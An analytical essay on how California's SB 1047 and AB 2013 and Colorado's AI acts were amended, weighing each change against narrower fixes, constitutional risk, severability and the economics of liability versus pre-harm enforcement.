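The definition of "critical harm" covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, disastrous cyberattacks on infrastructure, and disastrous crimes by a model acting with little supervision. Its last item, the catch-all, added "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Anthropic called the catch-all vague, and some cases support the complaint. For example, if someone uses a model to start a false rumour that causes a $2 billion bank run, a developer cannot easily tell whether that is a harm to public safety and security.

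The catch-all clause also covered harms that nothing else in the list did. Suppose someone follows a model's instructions to blow up a crowded train with ordinary explosives. No other item applies, because the weapon is not on the list, there is no cyberattack, and a human is in charge throughout. Replacing the clause with "mass casualties or $500 million of physical damage by any other means" would have covered the train bombing but not the bank run. The deletion Anthropic requested would have excluded both, so it was too broad a fix. Legislators kept the clause without clarifying it.

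The dispute over the timing of tests is the closest of the five. The June version required developers to have, before training began, a safety protocol naming specific tests "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. Anthropic objected that training can take several months and that companies are still learning how to test. If a developer started training in January and researchers published a much better test in March, the January list would be out of date. But the June version let developers modify their protocols if they sent the state a copy within ten business days, so the developer could have added the March test. It was still impossible for the developer to promise in January that the listed tests would be sufficient for a model that did not yet exist.

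A smaller fix would have kept the list as a plan and required the developer to record its reasons for any change. The final text instead required only a "testing procedure" before training. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to record, where reasonably possible, the specific tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat them. An auditor could learn from this record what the developer's assessment relied on, but not necessarily which planned tests the developer had dropped. Medical researchers register their planned measurements before a trial to prevent this kind of selective reporting. The loss was modest because the protocol still had to be specific enough for a third party to check whether the developer had followed it.

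### AB 2013 and the "high-level summary"

AB 2013, California's training-data law, lost more as it was changed. The law requires developers of *generative* AI, which produces content such as text and images, to publish information about the data they trained it on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how the bill changed after its introduction in January 2024. The Assembly's privacy committee supported it, arguing that Californians could not make informed purchases without knowing what data had gone into a product. Opponents said that its terms were vague, compliance might not be technically feasible and the bill would expose trade secrets.

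Committee amendments then required developers to publish only "a high-level summary" of the data instead of "a description". They also narrowed the definition of AI. The Senate let developers give the number of data points as a general range and added exemptions, including one for systems that operate aircraft. It later restricted the bill to generative AI.

The vagueness objection is valid. One developer could read "a description" as a paragraph and another as a hundred pages, and neither could be sure of having complied. But "a high-level summary" is also vague, because it doesn't specify how much detail is required. The amendment lowered the minimum without making it clearer. A standard form would have been a better cure. The European Commission published one for the equivalent duty in the EU AI Act in July 2025, but AB 2013 has none.

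The trade-secret objection is stronger. If a developer has to explain how it filters out poor-quality text, a competitor can copy the method. Some companies, such as DeepSeek with its R1 model, let anyone download a finished model but keep its training data private, which suggests that the data is valuable. The final text of SB 1047 offered a narrower fix. It required developers to publish their safety protocols, let them black out trade secrets, and gave the Attorney General access to the full version on request. AB 2013 could have kept "a description" on the same terms, so the change to "a high-level summary" was broader than necessary.

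The switch to ranges is a necessary compromise and is easier to defend. An exact count may help a competitor and is of little use to anyone else, but outsiders can still use a rough figure to estimate how much computing, and so how much energy, went into training.

Restricting the bill to generative AI fixed one fault, the broad definition of AI, but created a gap. Opponents had complained that the bill treated low-risk and high-risk systems alike. The amendment sorted systems by technology rather than risk, so the bill still covered a tool that makes birthday cards but no longer covered a system that only scores job applicants. The California Labor Federation had supported the bill because of concerns about AI in hiring and in judging workers' performance. Covering both generative and high-risk systems would have answered the objection while still covering hiring tools.

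The published disclosures show how little the final wording can require. OpenAI listed publicly available data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic (artificially generated) data. Much the same list would fit many of its competitors, so it gives almost no help to buyers choosing between products, or to competitors. Google issued one brief statement for all its generative services, from advertising to YouTube. It usefully acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information, but a reader cannot tell which product this applies to.

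Anthropic published more than either of them, including some details of how it obtained and processed its data. This weakens the trade-secret defence of the shorter statements, because a direct competitor gave fuller answers under the same law. It does not refute it, since Anthropic could have chosen the details least useful to others. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three disclosures is specific enough to protect personal data or copyright, or to change how developers train their models.

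The original wording might not have achieved that either. A novelist who wants to know whether a company trained a model on her book needs what Shen and colleagues call *membership access*, the ability to submit a document and get a yes or no. Even a long description of the data would not give her that, so she lost little from the amendment. The buyers whom the Assembly committee wanted to inform lost more, because a fuller description could have helped them compare products.

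How much more they would have learned is uncertain. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so a company could have published a thin "description" at little risk. Companies also have a reason to be vague that is unrelated to competitors, because a frank account of training data can help a copyright owner or privacy claimant sue. A trade-secret exception would not have removed that reason. xAI, the developer of Grok, sued on constitutional grounds to block the law even with its reduced duty.

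## Weighing a claim that the bill is unconstitutional

Nobody can be sure that a clause is unconstitutional until judges rule, whereas a reader can confirm a wrong cross-reference by checking the bill. A clause that a court strikes down protects nobody, so removing it beforehand may do little harm. But the companies that raise constitutional objections usually dislike the duty for other reasons too. A reviewer has to work out which part of the Constitution the objection relies on, how similar laws have fared in court, and whether the amendment removes the feature that the objection is about.

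### Four objections to state AI laws

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Many duties in AI bills are open to a *compelled speech* objection because they require a company to write and publish something. Courts review such requirements less strictly when the required statement is a plain fact about a product. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about lawyers' advertising, the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about a service, as long as the requirement was reasonable and not too burdensome.

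California's AB 587 went further. It required large social media companies to report to the Attorney General twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it made companies take positions on contested political questions. A few weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had upheld a block on a California children's online safety rule that required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce that exposure. To comply, companies had to judge which lawful content was harmful.

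These rulings seriously threaten a bill that makes developers assess whether a chatbot's answers are extremist or misleading, but they are a much weaker argument against a duty to report that a model failed a cybersecurity test. AB 2013's duty to summarise training data is closer to the cybersecurity example. In March 2026, a federal district judge in California refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's suit continued, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win. That early ruling does not decide the case.

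A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if officials can enforce it however they like. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a pavement and annoy passers-by. Courts tolerate much more vagueness in business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a rule requiring shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can plan ahead and ask the regulator what a rule means.

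A phrase can therefore be badly drafted and still constitutional. AB 2013's "high-level summary" may be an example, since xAI's vagueness claim also failed to get the law suspended in March.

The third objection is that the bill interferes with *interstate commerce*. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer that a state may not favour its own businesses or place excessive burdens on that trade. AI companies argue that a state law effectively regulates the whole country, because a developer usually trains one model for everyone. *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened this argument considerably. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all of it came from other states. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' challenge and held that a state law is not invalid merely because it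 changes how businesses elsewhere operate.

The objection still succeeds against a state law that treats out-of-state businesses worse than local ones. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that made it easier for local wineries than for out-of-state ones to ship wine to customers. An AI law that applies equally to every developer doing business in the state avoids this problem, but a court may still weigh its burden on trade against its local benefits.

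Finally, a state law may *conflict with federal law*. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) concerned two California laws on election deepfakes. One, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label deceptive content. A federal district judge held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what users post and expressly overrides inconsistent state laws. He struck down the other law on free-speech grounds.

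The objection that federal law preempts a state AI bill usually fails when there is no federal statute to support it. In *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019), the Supreme Court let Virginia keep its ban on uranium mining, and Justice Gorsuch wrote in the lead opinion that a general federal interest is not enough to displace a state law. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, though federal drafts contain preemption clauses. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force, according to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). The task force can bring lawsuits, but a president cannot repeal state laws by order.

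### What a narrower text is worth

Suppose a bill would provide 100 units of protection but has only a 40% chance of surviving in court. Its expected protection is 100 × 0.4 = 40. An amendment narrows the bill so that it provides 70 units and has a 90% chance of surviving. This raises the expected protection to 70 × 0.9 = 63, so the amendment is worth making. The original would be the better choice only if its chance of surviving were above 63%.

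| Text | Protection if it survives | Chance of surviving | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Narrowed, objection cured | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Narrowed, objection still present | 70 | 40% | 28 |
| Narrowed less, objection mostly cured | 85 | 80% | 68 |

The third row describes an amendment that gives up protection on constitutional grounds but leaves the disputed feature in place. For example, if the complaint about a reporting duty is that companies must state opinions, requiring the report once a year instead of twice still makes them state opinions. The fourth row shows that an amendment can improve on the original bill and still give up more than necessary. The amendment is worth 63 and the original 40, but a more modest amendment would have been worth 68.

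The survival chances are guesses, and lobbyists have a reason to guess low. It helps to ask a lawyer who predicts defeat to name the closest decided case and to estimate the narrowed text's chances too. If honest estimates for the original run from 50% to 75%, the calculation cannot settle the matter, because that range includes the 63% threshold.

### When a court would strike only one clause

The calculation above assumes that a court would either uphold or strike down the whole bill. But courts often strike out the invalid part and leave the rest in force, a practice called *severability*. They ask whether the rest can work without the invalid part and whether the legislature would have wanted it to. Many laws contain a severability clause. Colorado Attorney General (2026) put one in the proposed rules for the state's new AI law. The law itself has none, but a general Colorado statute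 directs courts to save the valid parts of an act where they can.

Severability changes the comparison. Suppose the original bill consists of a disputed clause worth 30 and a remainder worth 70, and the narrowed text is just the remainder. Under the same odds, the original has three possible outcomes.

| What the court finds | Chance | Protection left if the whole law falls | Protection left if only the invalid part falls |
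|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is valid | 40% | 100 | 100 |
| Only the disputed clause is invalid | 50% | 0 | 70 |
| The remainder is invalid too | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected protection | | 40 | 75 |

If the court would sever the clause, the original has an expected protection of 75 and the narrowed text still has 63. Deleting the clause in advance gives up a 40% chance of keeping its protection, worth 30, without making the rest of the bill any safer. If it is unclear whether the court would sever, the original's expected protection is 40 plus 35 times the chance that it would, so the original is better once that chance exceeds about 66%.

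Deleting the clause can still avoid legal costs and delay. Suppose a lawsuit over the clause would suspend the entire law for two of its first ten years, and the narrowed text would avoid any suspension. The original's 75 would then fall to 60, slightly below the narrowed text's 63. The two would be equal if the suspension lasted 1.6 years.

The two Ninth Circuit cases show that a law's structure can affect how much of it survives a challenge to one part. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court sent severability back to the trial judge. California later settled, agreeing not to enforce the disputed reporting duties, and kept a separate duty on platforms to publish their terms of service. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the appeals court kept the block on the assessment rule and the clauses that depended on it, but lifted it from the rest of the law and told the trial judge to reconsider. A drafter can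 therefore put a disputed duty in its own section, avoid using its terms elsewhere and add a severability clause. These changes remove no protection, so a legislator who hears that a clause is risky should consider them before deleting it.

### Colorado's 2024 act and its delays

Colorado's SB 24-205 covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in making, a "consequential decision" about someone, such as whether to hire them. It placed duties on developers and on *deployers*, the businesses and public bodies that use the systems. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

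Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and review each system every year. If a deployer discovered that a system had discriminated, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers had to give people affected by a decision a notice, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. Developers had to give deployers the information needed for their assessments and report known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

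Within weeks of the signing in May 2024, Governor Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, said publicly that they wanted to revise it. The legislature passed no revision in 2025. That May, Polis, Weiser and several other Democratic politicians asked lawmakers to delay the act until January 2027, according to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In August, Weiser described the law as "really problematic", and Polis called a special session. Lawmakers again could not agree on amendments, so they only postponed the start to June 30, 2026.

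Polis then convened a working group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). The group published its draft replacement on March 17, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the draft dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans and relied mainly on notices.

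### The lawsuit and the halt to enforcement

xAI sued on April 9, 23 days after the working group published its draft. It made the first three objections above, on speech, vagueness and interstate commerce. Instead of claiming a conflict with federal law, it added a claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts discrimination by government.

xAI's main target was the definition of algorithmic discrimination. This covered unlawful differences in treatment or impact, but exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI argued that the state was forcing it to change what Grok tells people so that the answers matched Colorado's views. On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join the case on xAI's side. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) objected both to the exception and to the duty to prevent unintentional *disparate impact*,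 meaning a worse outcome for one group from a rule that looks neutral.

The speech claim was probably strongest where a developer had to publish statements about how it manages bias, since those statements resemble the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*. It is weaker where a deployer uses a system to score job applicants. States have long prohibited discriminatory hiring, and an employer cannot avoid those laws by expressing its decision as a number. Colorado is outside the Ninth Circuit, so its federal judges may follow the California rulings but do not have to.

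xAI's other two objections look weaker. The complaint describes "high-risk artificial intelligence system" as inadequately defined, but it also quotes the definition and states without hesitation that Grok meets it. The phrase "historical discrimination" is harder to apply. On interstate commerce, xAI pointed out that it has no offices in Colorado and that the act protects residents even when the AI system operates elsewhere. But it also acknowledged having many registered users and some business customers in the state, and *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* makes it hard for a company that sells in a state to escape the state's rules.

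No judge has ruled on any of these claims. On the day the Justice Department stepped in, it joined xAI and Weiser in asking the court to suspend the deadlines in the case, because lawmakers might soon replace the act. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. Under his order, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, for the 2024 act or any replacement, to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. The attorney general may not investigate or penalise companies, even later, for any violation that occurs before the end of the 14th day after the ruling on that request. The 14 days begin only with that ruling, which may be months away, although some news reports called the order a 14-day stay.

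### What replaced the act

Rodriguez and other Democratic leaders introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1. The House passed it 57 to 6, according to The Colorado Sun's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026), or 56 to 7, according to Colorado Politics' *Fate of new AI regulation bill in Colorado* (2026). Polis signed the bill 13 days after it was introduced.

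Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to tell people when automated technology will "materially influence" a consequential decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and request a review by a trained human who has the authority to overturn the decision and must not simply accept the machine's output. Deployers need offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which gives them more room to refuse on grounds of cost than the old "technically feasible" condition. The bill imposes no duty of reasonable care and requires no risk-management programme, impact assessments or reports to the attorney general about discrimination.

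Some parts of the new law are stricter. Companies must keep records for at least three years. Small businesses lose their exemption, and companies can no longer defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognised risk framework, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). Existing discrimination law still applies, and developers and deployers share liability according to fault. A contract between them cannot shift the cost of one party's own discrimination to the other. Victims still have some recourse after a discriminatory decision, but the law no longer requires the assessments that might have prevented it.

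The new law also includes a right to cure. If the attorney general thinks a company can correct a violation, he must notify it and wait 60 days before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Rodriguez set the right to expire on January 1, 2030. Westword (2026) reported that the working group's draft allowed up to 90 days and set no end date for the right. However, Adam Burrows of the investment firm Range Ventures told Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026) that the group had left the issue out because it could not agree. Burrows objected that a start-up founded in two years would need the same chance to learn the rules. Rodriguez thought that by 2030 companies should know whether they were giving people a notice.

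The expiry clause appears to contain a drafting fault. It repeals the whole subsection on the right to cure, including the requirement that the attorney general report each January on enforcement actions and the cure periods offered. The reports start in 2028, so lawmakers will receive only two before the requirement expires. Repealing only the paragraphs that create the right to cure would fix this.

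### How much the lawsuit required

The court order required Colorado to stop enforcing the act temporarily, but not to remove any of its duties. The lawsuit cannot have caused the main changes in SB 26-189, because the working group had published them more than three weeks before xAI sued. Rodriguez estimated that 98% of the bill came from the group's draft. The parties also gave the prospect of a new law as their reason for halting the case, so to some extent the rewrite led to the halt.

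Federal pressure may still have influenced the group. President Trump issued his executive order on state AI laws three months before the group's draft, and Rodriguez told a committee that the new bill reflected the federal government's change of direction. The lawsuit may also have helped the bill pass so quickly. But business complaints about cost had been driving the effort since 2024, long before either event. When the technology company Palantir announced in February 2026 that it would move its headquarters from Denver to Miami, some people blamed the AI act, which had not yet taken effect.

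A reader can still assess the new law as a response to the lawsuit by asking, for each objection, whether a smaller change might have answered it.

| Objection | A smaller change | What SB 26-189 did |
|---|---|---|
| The diversity exception promotes the state's own view | Delete the exception | Removed the duty to prevent discrimination |
| Developers must publish contested statements about bias | Require facts and test results instead | Removed the public statements and the reports on discrimination |
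| Key terms are vague | Use definitions from existing civil rights law | Dropped those terms and added "materially influence" |
| The act reaches conduct outside Colorado | Limit it to jobs, homes and services in Colorado | Still covered residents, and added outsiders seeking opportunities in Colorado |

SB 26-189 is broader than needed to cure the first two objections. Deleting the diversity exception would not have satisfied the Justice Department, which also objects to any duty to prevent disparate impact. That broader objection is far from certain to succeed. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under federal housing law but warned that racial quotas would raise constitutional problems. Even if the Justice Department were right, Colorado could have kept a duty to check AI systems for intentional discrimination.

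The new law leaves room for much the same dispute over the other two objections. Lawyers now argue over "materially influence" instead of "high-risk". The new definition of a consumer includes someone in Texas who applies for a job in Denver, which gives Colorado a better reason to regulate the decision but does not narrow the law's reach.

Severability further weakens the case for the rewrite. xAI argues in its complaint that the definition of algorithmic discrimination underlies nearly all of the act's main duties. If a court had struck down those duties and severed them, Colorado would probably have kept the notices, data correction and appeals, since a deployer can provide these without deciding what counts as discrimination. SB 26-189 keeps much the same provisions. The rewrite could therefore save Colorado time and legal costs, but it gave up any chance of winning in court on the other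 duties.

### What the people involved thought of it

Rodriguez was unhappy with his own bill. "Everybody lost and everybody won," he said after it passed, adding that consumers had kept some protection but less than he wanted. He told fellow senators that technology companies had spent huge sums to influence the outcome, that the bill contained "no testing, no requirements," and that people would merely be told a machine had been involved. He is right that the bill doesn't require testing, but he undersells the right to human review and the documents that developers must supply.

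The Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended the working group, and its president, Loren Furman, was a member. The Chamber officially asked for amendments to SB 26-189, but Furman said the bill struck a reasonable balance and was probably as good as it could be. The People's Alliance for Responsible Technology, a coalition of unions and consumer groups, called it a good first step and welcomed the chance to hold developers accountable for discrimination. Representative Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said it did "nowhere near enough".

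Support from both business and labour shows that the compromise was acceptable to organised groups that knew the alternatives. But those alternatives had changed since 2024. By May 2026 the attorney general had agreed to hold off enforcing the old act indefinitely, so a coalition that rejected the compromise could not count on getting the original protections instead.

### Since the signing

The new law leaves important details to the attorney general, who published proposed rules on August 11, 2026, and a revised draft on October 6. Under the October draft, if a manager sees a tool's score or recommendation and makes a matching decision, the law presumes that the tool influenced the decision. National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) explains that this presumption applies even if the manager interviews every candidate and reads their files, though the employer can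 present evidence to rebut it. Rejection notices would also have to give the main reasons for the decision and disclose any score the employer used. These rules could restore some of the explanation that lawmakers removed from the 2024 act.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which is separate from the Colorado Chamber, argued that parts of the draft rules went beyond the law. Crenshaw (2026) made its case in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asking for a narrower presumption and at least twelve months for companies to comply. The law expressly allows the attorney general to create presumptions about material influence, so the dispute is over how far they should reach. Weiser's department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw replied that the promise does not bind the state and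 gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

Enforcement will start small, whatever the rules say. Lawmakers gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming the department would need less than half of one full-time employee.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted the final rules in November. They cover loan servicing and debt collection, and set out when a company may refuse a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even the narrower act. To succeed in court, that argument would have to show that the act conflicts with a statute Congress has passed.

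The adoption of the rules also gave xAI 28 days to seek an injunction against the new law and, if necessary, amend its complaint. That period was still open as of November 27, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI would need new arguments, since the definition it attacked most strongly no longer exists. The April order still prevents the attorney general from enforcing the law, even after it takes effect in January. If xAI never asks for an injunction, there will be no ruling to start the 14-day countdown, and the parties may have to ask the judge when enforcement can begin.

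## Judging changes to liability and enforcement

A legal duty is much weaker if nobody can penalise a breach. In Colorado, a court order will keep the attorney general from enforcing the new act even after it takes effect. Legislators can also weaken enforcement by amending a bill's clauses on penalties, lawsuits and regulators, and a reviewer who compares only the duties will miss this.

The sharpest dispute of this kind was over the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators replaced most pre-harm enforcement with what the company called deterrence, meaning that the state would largely let developers decide what their safety protocols contained, then hold them responsible if a catastrophe happened. Senator Wiener announced amendments on August 15 that adopted part of this plan. Six days later, Anthropic (2024) told Governor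 Newsom that the new bill seemed about halfway between the company's version and the original.

### What the state could do about each violation

One way to judge an enforcement change is to list the ways a developer might break the law and ask what the state could do about each. The table covers the time before any catastrophe. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something.

| What the developer does | July bill | Anthropic's request | Final bill |
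|---|---|---|---|
| Writes no safety protocol | Penalty | Penalty | Injunction |
| Writes a protocol and ignores it | Penalty | Penalty | Injunction |
| Follows a feeble protocol | Penalty | Nothing | Injunction |
| Lies about following its protocol | Penalty, or a perjury charge if the lie is in its certificate | Penalty | Injunction, or action under older laws |
| Injures one person by following a feeble protocol | Penalty | Nothing new | Penalty |
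| Creates an imminent danger of catastrophe | Penalty | Penalty | Penalty |

Legislators did less than Anthropic wanted in some places and more in others. The company had asked them to keep pre-harm enforcement, including large penalties, for developers that failed to write, publish or carry out a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. Except for a penalty for mistreating whistleblowers, the final bill let the Attorney General seek civil penalties from a developer only if a violation caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. A company that never wrote a protocol would therefore have faced a penalty under Anthropic's proposal, but not under the bill that passed. A prosecutor might have tried California's general law against unlawful business practices, but its usual maximum of $2,500 per violation is tiny compared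 with the cost of a $100 million model.

Anthropic objected that the state would judge the content of protocols before anyone knew what a good one looked like. Its own list fixes that problem and keeps the penalties for having no protocol, ignoring it or lying about it. Under the narrower-fix test, the harm-only rule is therefore an overbroad fix even for someone who accepts the whole complaint. For someone who thinks the state should judge protocols from the start, there was no problem to fix, so the change is a pure weakening. It could be a necessary trade only if every penalty before harm were a mistake, and Anthropic did not claim that.

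The lost penalty was modest. The California Legislature's final text caps it at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), had also quoted a 10% cap in April. Ten percent is $10 million for a $100 million model and about $49 million for a model as costly as Grok 4.

The final text also counted any death or bodily harm to a person, harm to property, or theft as "harm", not only a catastrophe. If a developer neglected its security and a criminal copied the model, the state could argue that the violation had already caused a theft, even if the criminal had not yet used the model. The case is harder if a developer skipped its tests and released a model that has no known victims. If that model could help design a pathogen, an attack might come soon or never, and a court could reasonably rule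 either way on whether the risk was "imminent". Legislators could have settled this by explicitly penalizing the release of an untested model.

### The case for punishing catastrophes

Anthropic argued from its own experience that a state agency that had never built AI models could easily require the wrong precautions. Companies would then spend money on those instead of better ones, and the rules might lock in poor practice for years. Anthropic's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting a safety policy, the first of its kind in the industry, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. The policy was less than a year old, and the company was still working out what it meant.

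Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would publish their protocols, compare them and improve them. If a defect in a protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if a criminal had set the events in motion. Anthropic contrasted this with the case of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. It argued that courts would not blame the laptop's maker, who cannot stop such a use, whereas a developer can train an AI model to refuse. The company added that this approach should appeal to people who doubt the risk, since they could decline to guard against it "at their own peril".

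The standard economic analysis supports part of this argument. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared the threat of lawsuits with rules imposed in advance as ways to control risk. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it costs less to administer because courts act only after an accident. It works worse when the harm could exceed what the company can pay, or when the company may escape suit because victims cannot trace the harm to it. Many dangerous activities have some features that favor liability and others that favor regulation, and Shavell concluded that combining the two is often best.

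In 2024, developers knew more than the state, but a frontier model could cause more harm than its developer could pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion is about to release a model with a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safety measure would reduce that chance to 1%.

| Who bears the cost of harm | What the measure is worth to them |
|---|---|
| The public, if nobody compensates it | 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion |
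| The developer, if it pays for any harm it causes | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million |
| The developer, if it pays only when careless | 2% × $10 billion = $200 million |
| The developer, if it pays only when careless and half the suits fail | 1% × $10 billion = $100 million |

A developer that is liable only when careless has more reason to buy the measure, because a careful company owes nothing and so escapes the whole 2% risk. This assumes that a court would blame any accident on the missing measure. Even then, the company would lose money on a $300 million measure that is well worth its cost to the public. People who doubt the risk would not bear it alone either, because $90 billion of the harm would fall on others.

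The penalty that legislators removed would not have closed this gap. A $10 million fine would not persuade a company to spend $300 million if the threat of a lawsuit had not. The penalty mattered more for cheap precautions. Suppose a $5 million set of tests would lower the chance of the same disaster by one in ten thousand. That reduction is worth $10 million to the public but only $1 million to the developer, if a court holds it liable only for harm the tests would have prevented. A $10 million penalty with a 50% chance of detection would raise the developer's expected cost of skipping the tests from $1 million to $6 million, which is more than the tests cost.

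Victims would also have trouble proving that a particular model caused their loss. An attacker might consult two chatbots, several textbooks and a chemist, and the developers would hold many of the records. The final bill made this somewhat easier by requiring developers to take reasonable care to ensure that harms resulting from a model's actions could be traced to it. It excluded harm enabled by public information, but only if an ordinary person could reasonably find the same information without a covered model. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the exclusion would not apply to a model that combined obscure virology papers into instructions for a weapon.

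Lack of knowledge is also a problem for courts. After a disaster, a judge or jury would have to decide what a good protocol would have contained, and they are unlikely to know more about AI than a specialised agency. They would have the advantage of knowing what went wrong. But if catastrophes are rare, courts will decide few cases, so developers will learn little from them about what the law requires.

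### Reputation, insurance and court orders

Defenders of deterrence can reply that a company stands to lose more than court damages. Customers may leave after even a minor accident, and executives care about their own reputations. This is a good reason to expect some caution without a regulator, but it does not remove the gap in the table, because the company's $10 billion value already includes its reputation. Its owners can lose no more than that, so a disaster causing $100 billion in damage is no worse for them than one causing $10 billion.

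The gap is smaller for developers that are worth far more than $10 billion or belong to companies that are. The final bill also let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had unreasonably structured themselves to avoid liability and this would make it harder for victims to recover damages. It also voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability onto its users. These provisions help victims collect from assets that exist, but a group worth $10 billion still could not pay $100 billion.

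Insurance could make developers more careful, because an insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the developer and charge careless companies more. But a developer with $10 billion has little reason to buy $100 billion of cover, since without it the victims would bear most of the losses the developer couldn't pay. SB 1047 did not require insurance, and insurers had little experience on which to base prices. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by requiring operators to carry insurance and, after a serious accident, to contribute to a shared fund. Federal inspectors also enforce safety rules before any accident happens.

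For SB 1047, the best reply is that the Attorney General could still ask a court for an injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic read this as broad authority to enforce the entire bill and thought it could lead to overreach. The sponsor's overview described the bar as high, because California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. That may understate the state's position, because SB 1047 expressly allowed injunctions. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), which involved an ordinance that did the same, the California Supreme Court held that when a government is likely to win its case, courts should presume that the public interest outweighs the defendant's.

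An injunction against releasing a model could cost a developer months of sales, far more than a $10 million penalty. But it deters only if the Attorney General acts in time. A developer could skip its tests and run them only if sued, losing little except legal fees. If the public had already downloaded the model, no order could recover the copies. Injunctions therefore make up for much of the deterrence lost by removing the penalty when the state is watching a closed model, but very little of it when a downloadable model's faults are discovered after release.

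### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

According to Foley & Lardner (2024), the July bill required a safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The August amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model.

A person takes *reasonable care* if they behave as a sensible person would in the same situation. This is the ordinary test for negligence. California already imposes a general duty of ordinary care, which the Senate Judiciary Committee cited in its analysis of the bill. Courts have applied such duties to new technologies for more than a century. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his *Guide to SB 1047*, calls reasonable care the default standard in common law and stresses that nobody has to prove a model is safe.

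*Reasonable assurance* refers to confidence in a result. Financial auditors use the phrase to mean high but not absolute confidence that accounts contain no serious errors. American nuclear regulators ask for reasonable assurance that a plant will adequately protect the public. The phrase had no settled meaning for AI models, though the bill did not require certainty.

The difference matters when good tests give an unclear answer. Suppose a developer hires the best biologists it can find, runs every known test, and still cannot tell whether its model would help an amateur make a virus. Under the July wording, it would not meet the standard, because it has little assurance despite having been careful. Under the August wording, it could say that it had done what a sensible developer would do.

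This argument would often fail, because a sensible developer facing that result might decide not to release the model. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand suggested that a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that loss. A precaution that lowers the chance of a $100 billion harm by one in ten thousand is therefore worth up to $10 million. Reasonable care requires more caution as the possible harm grows.

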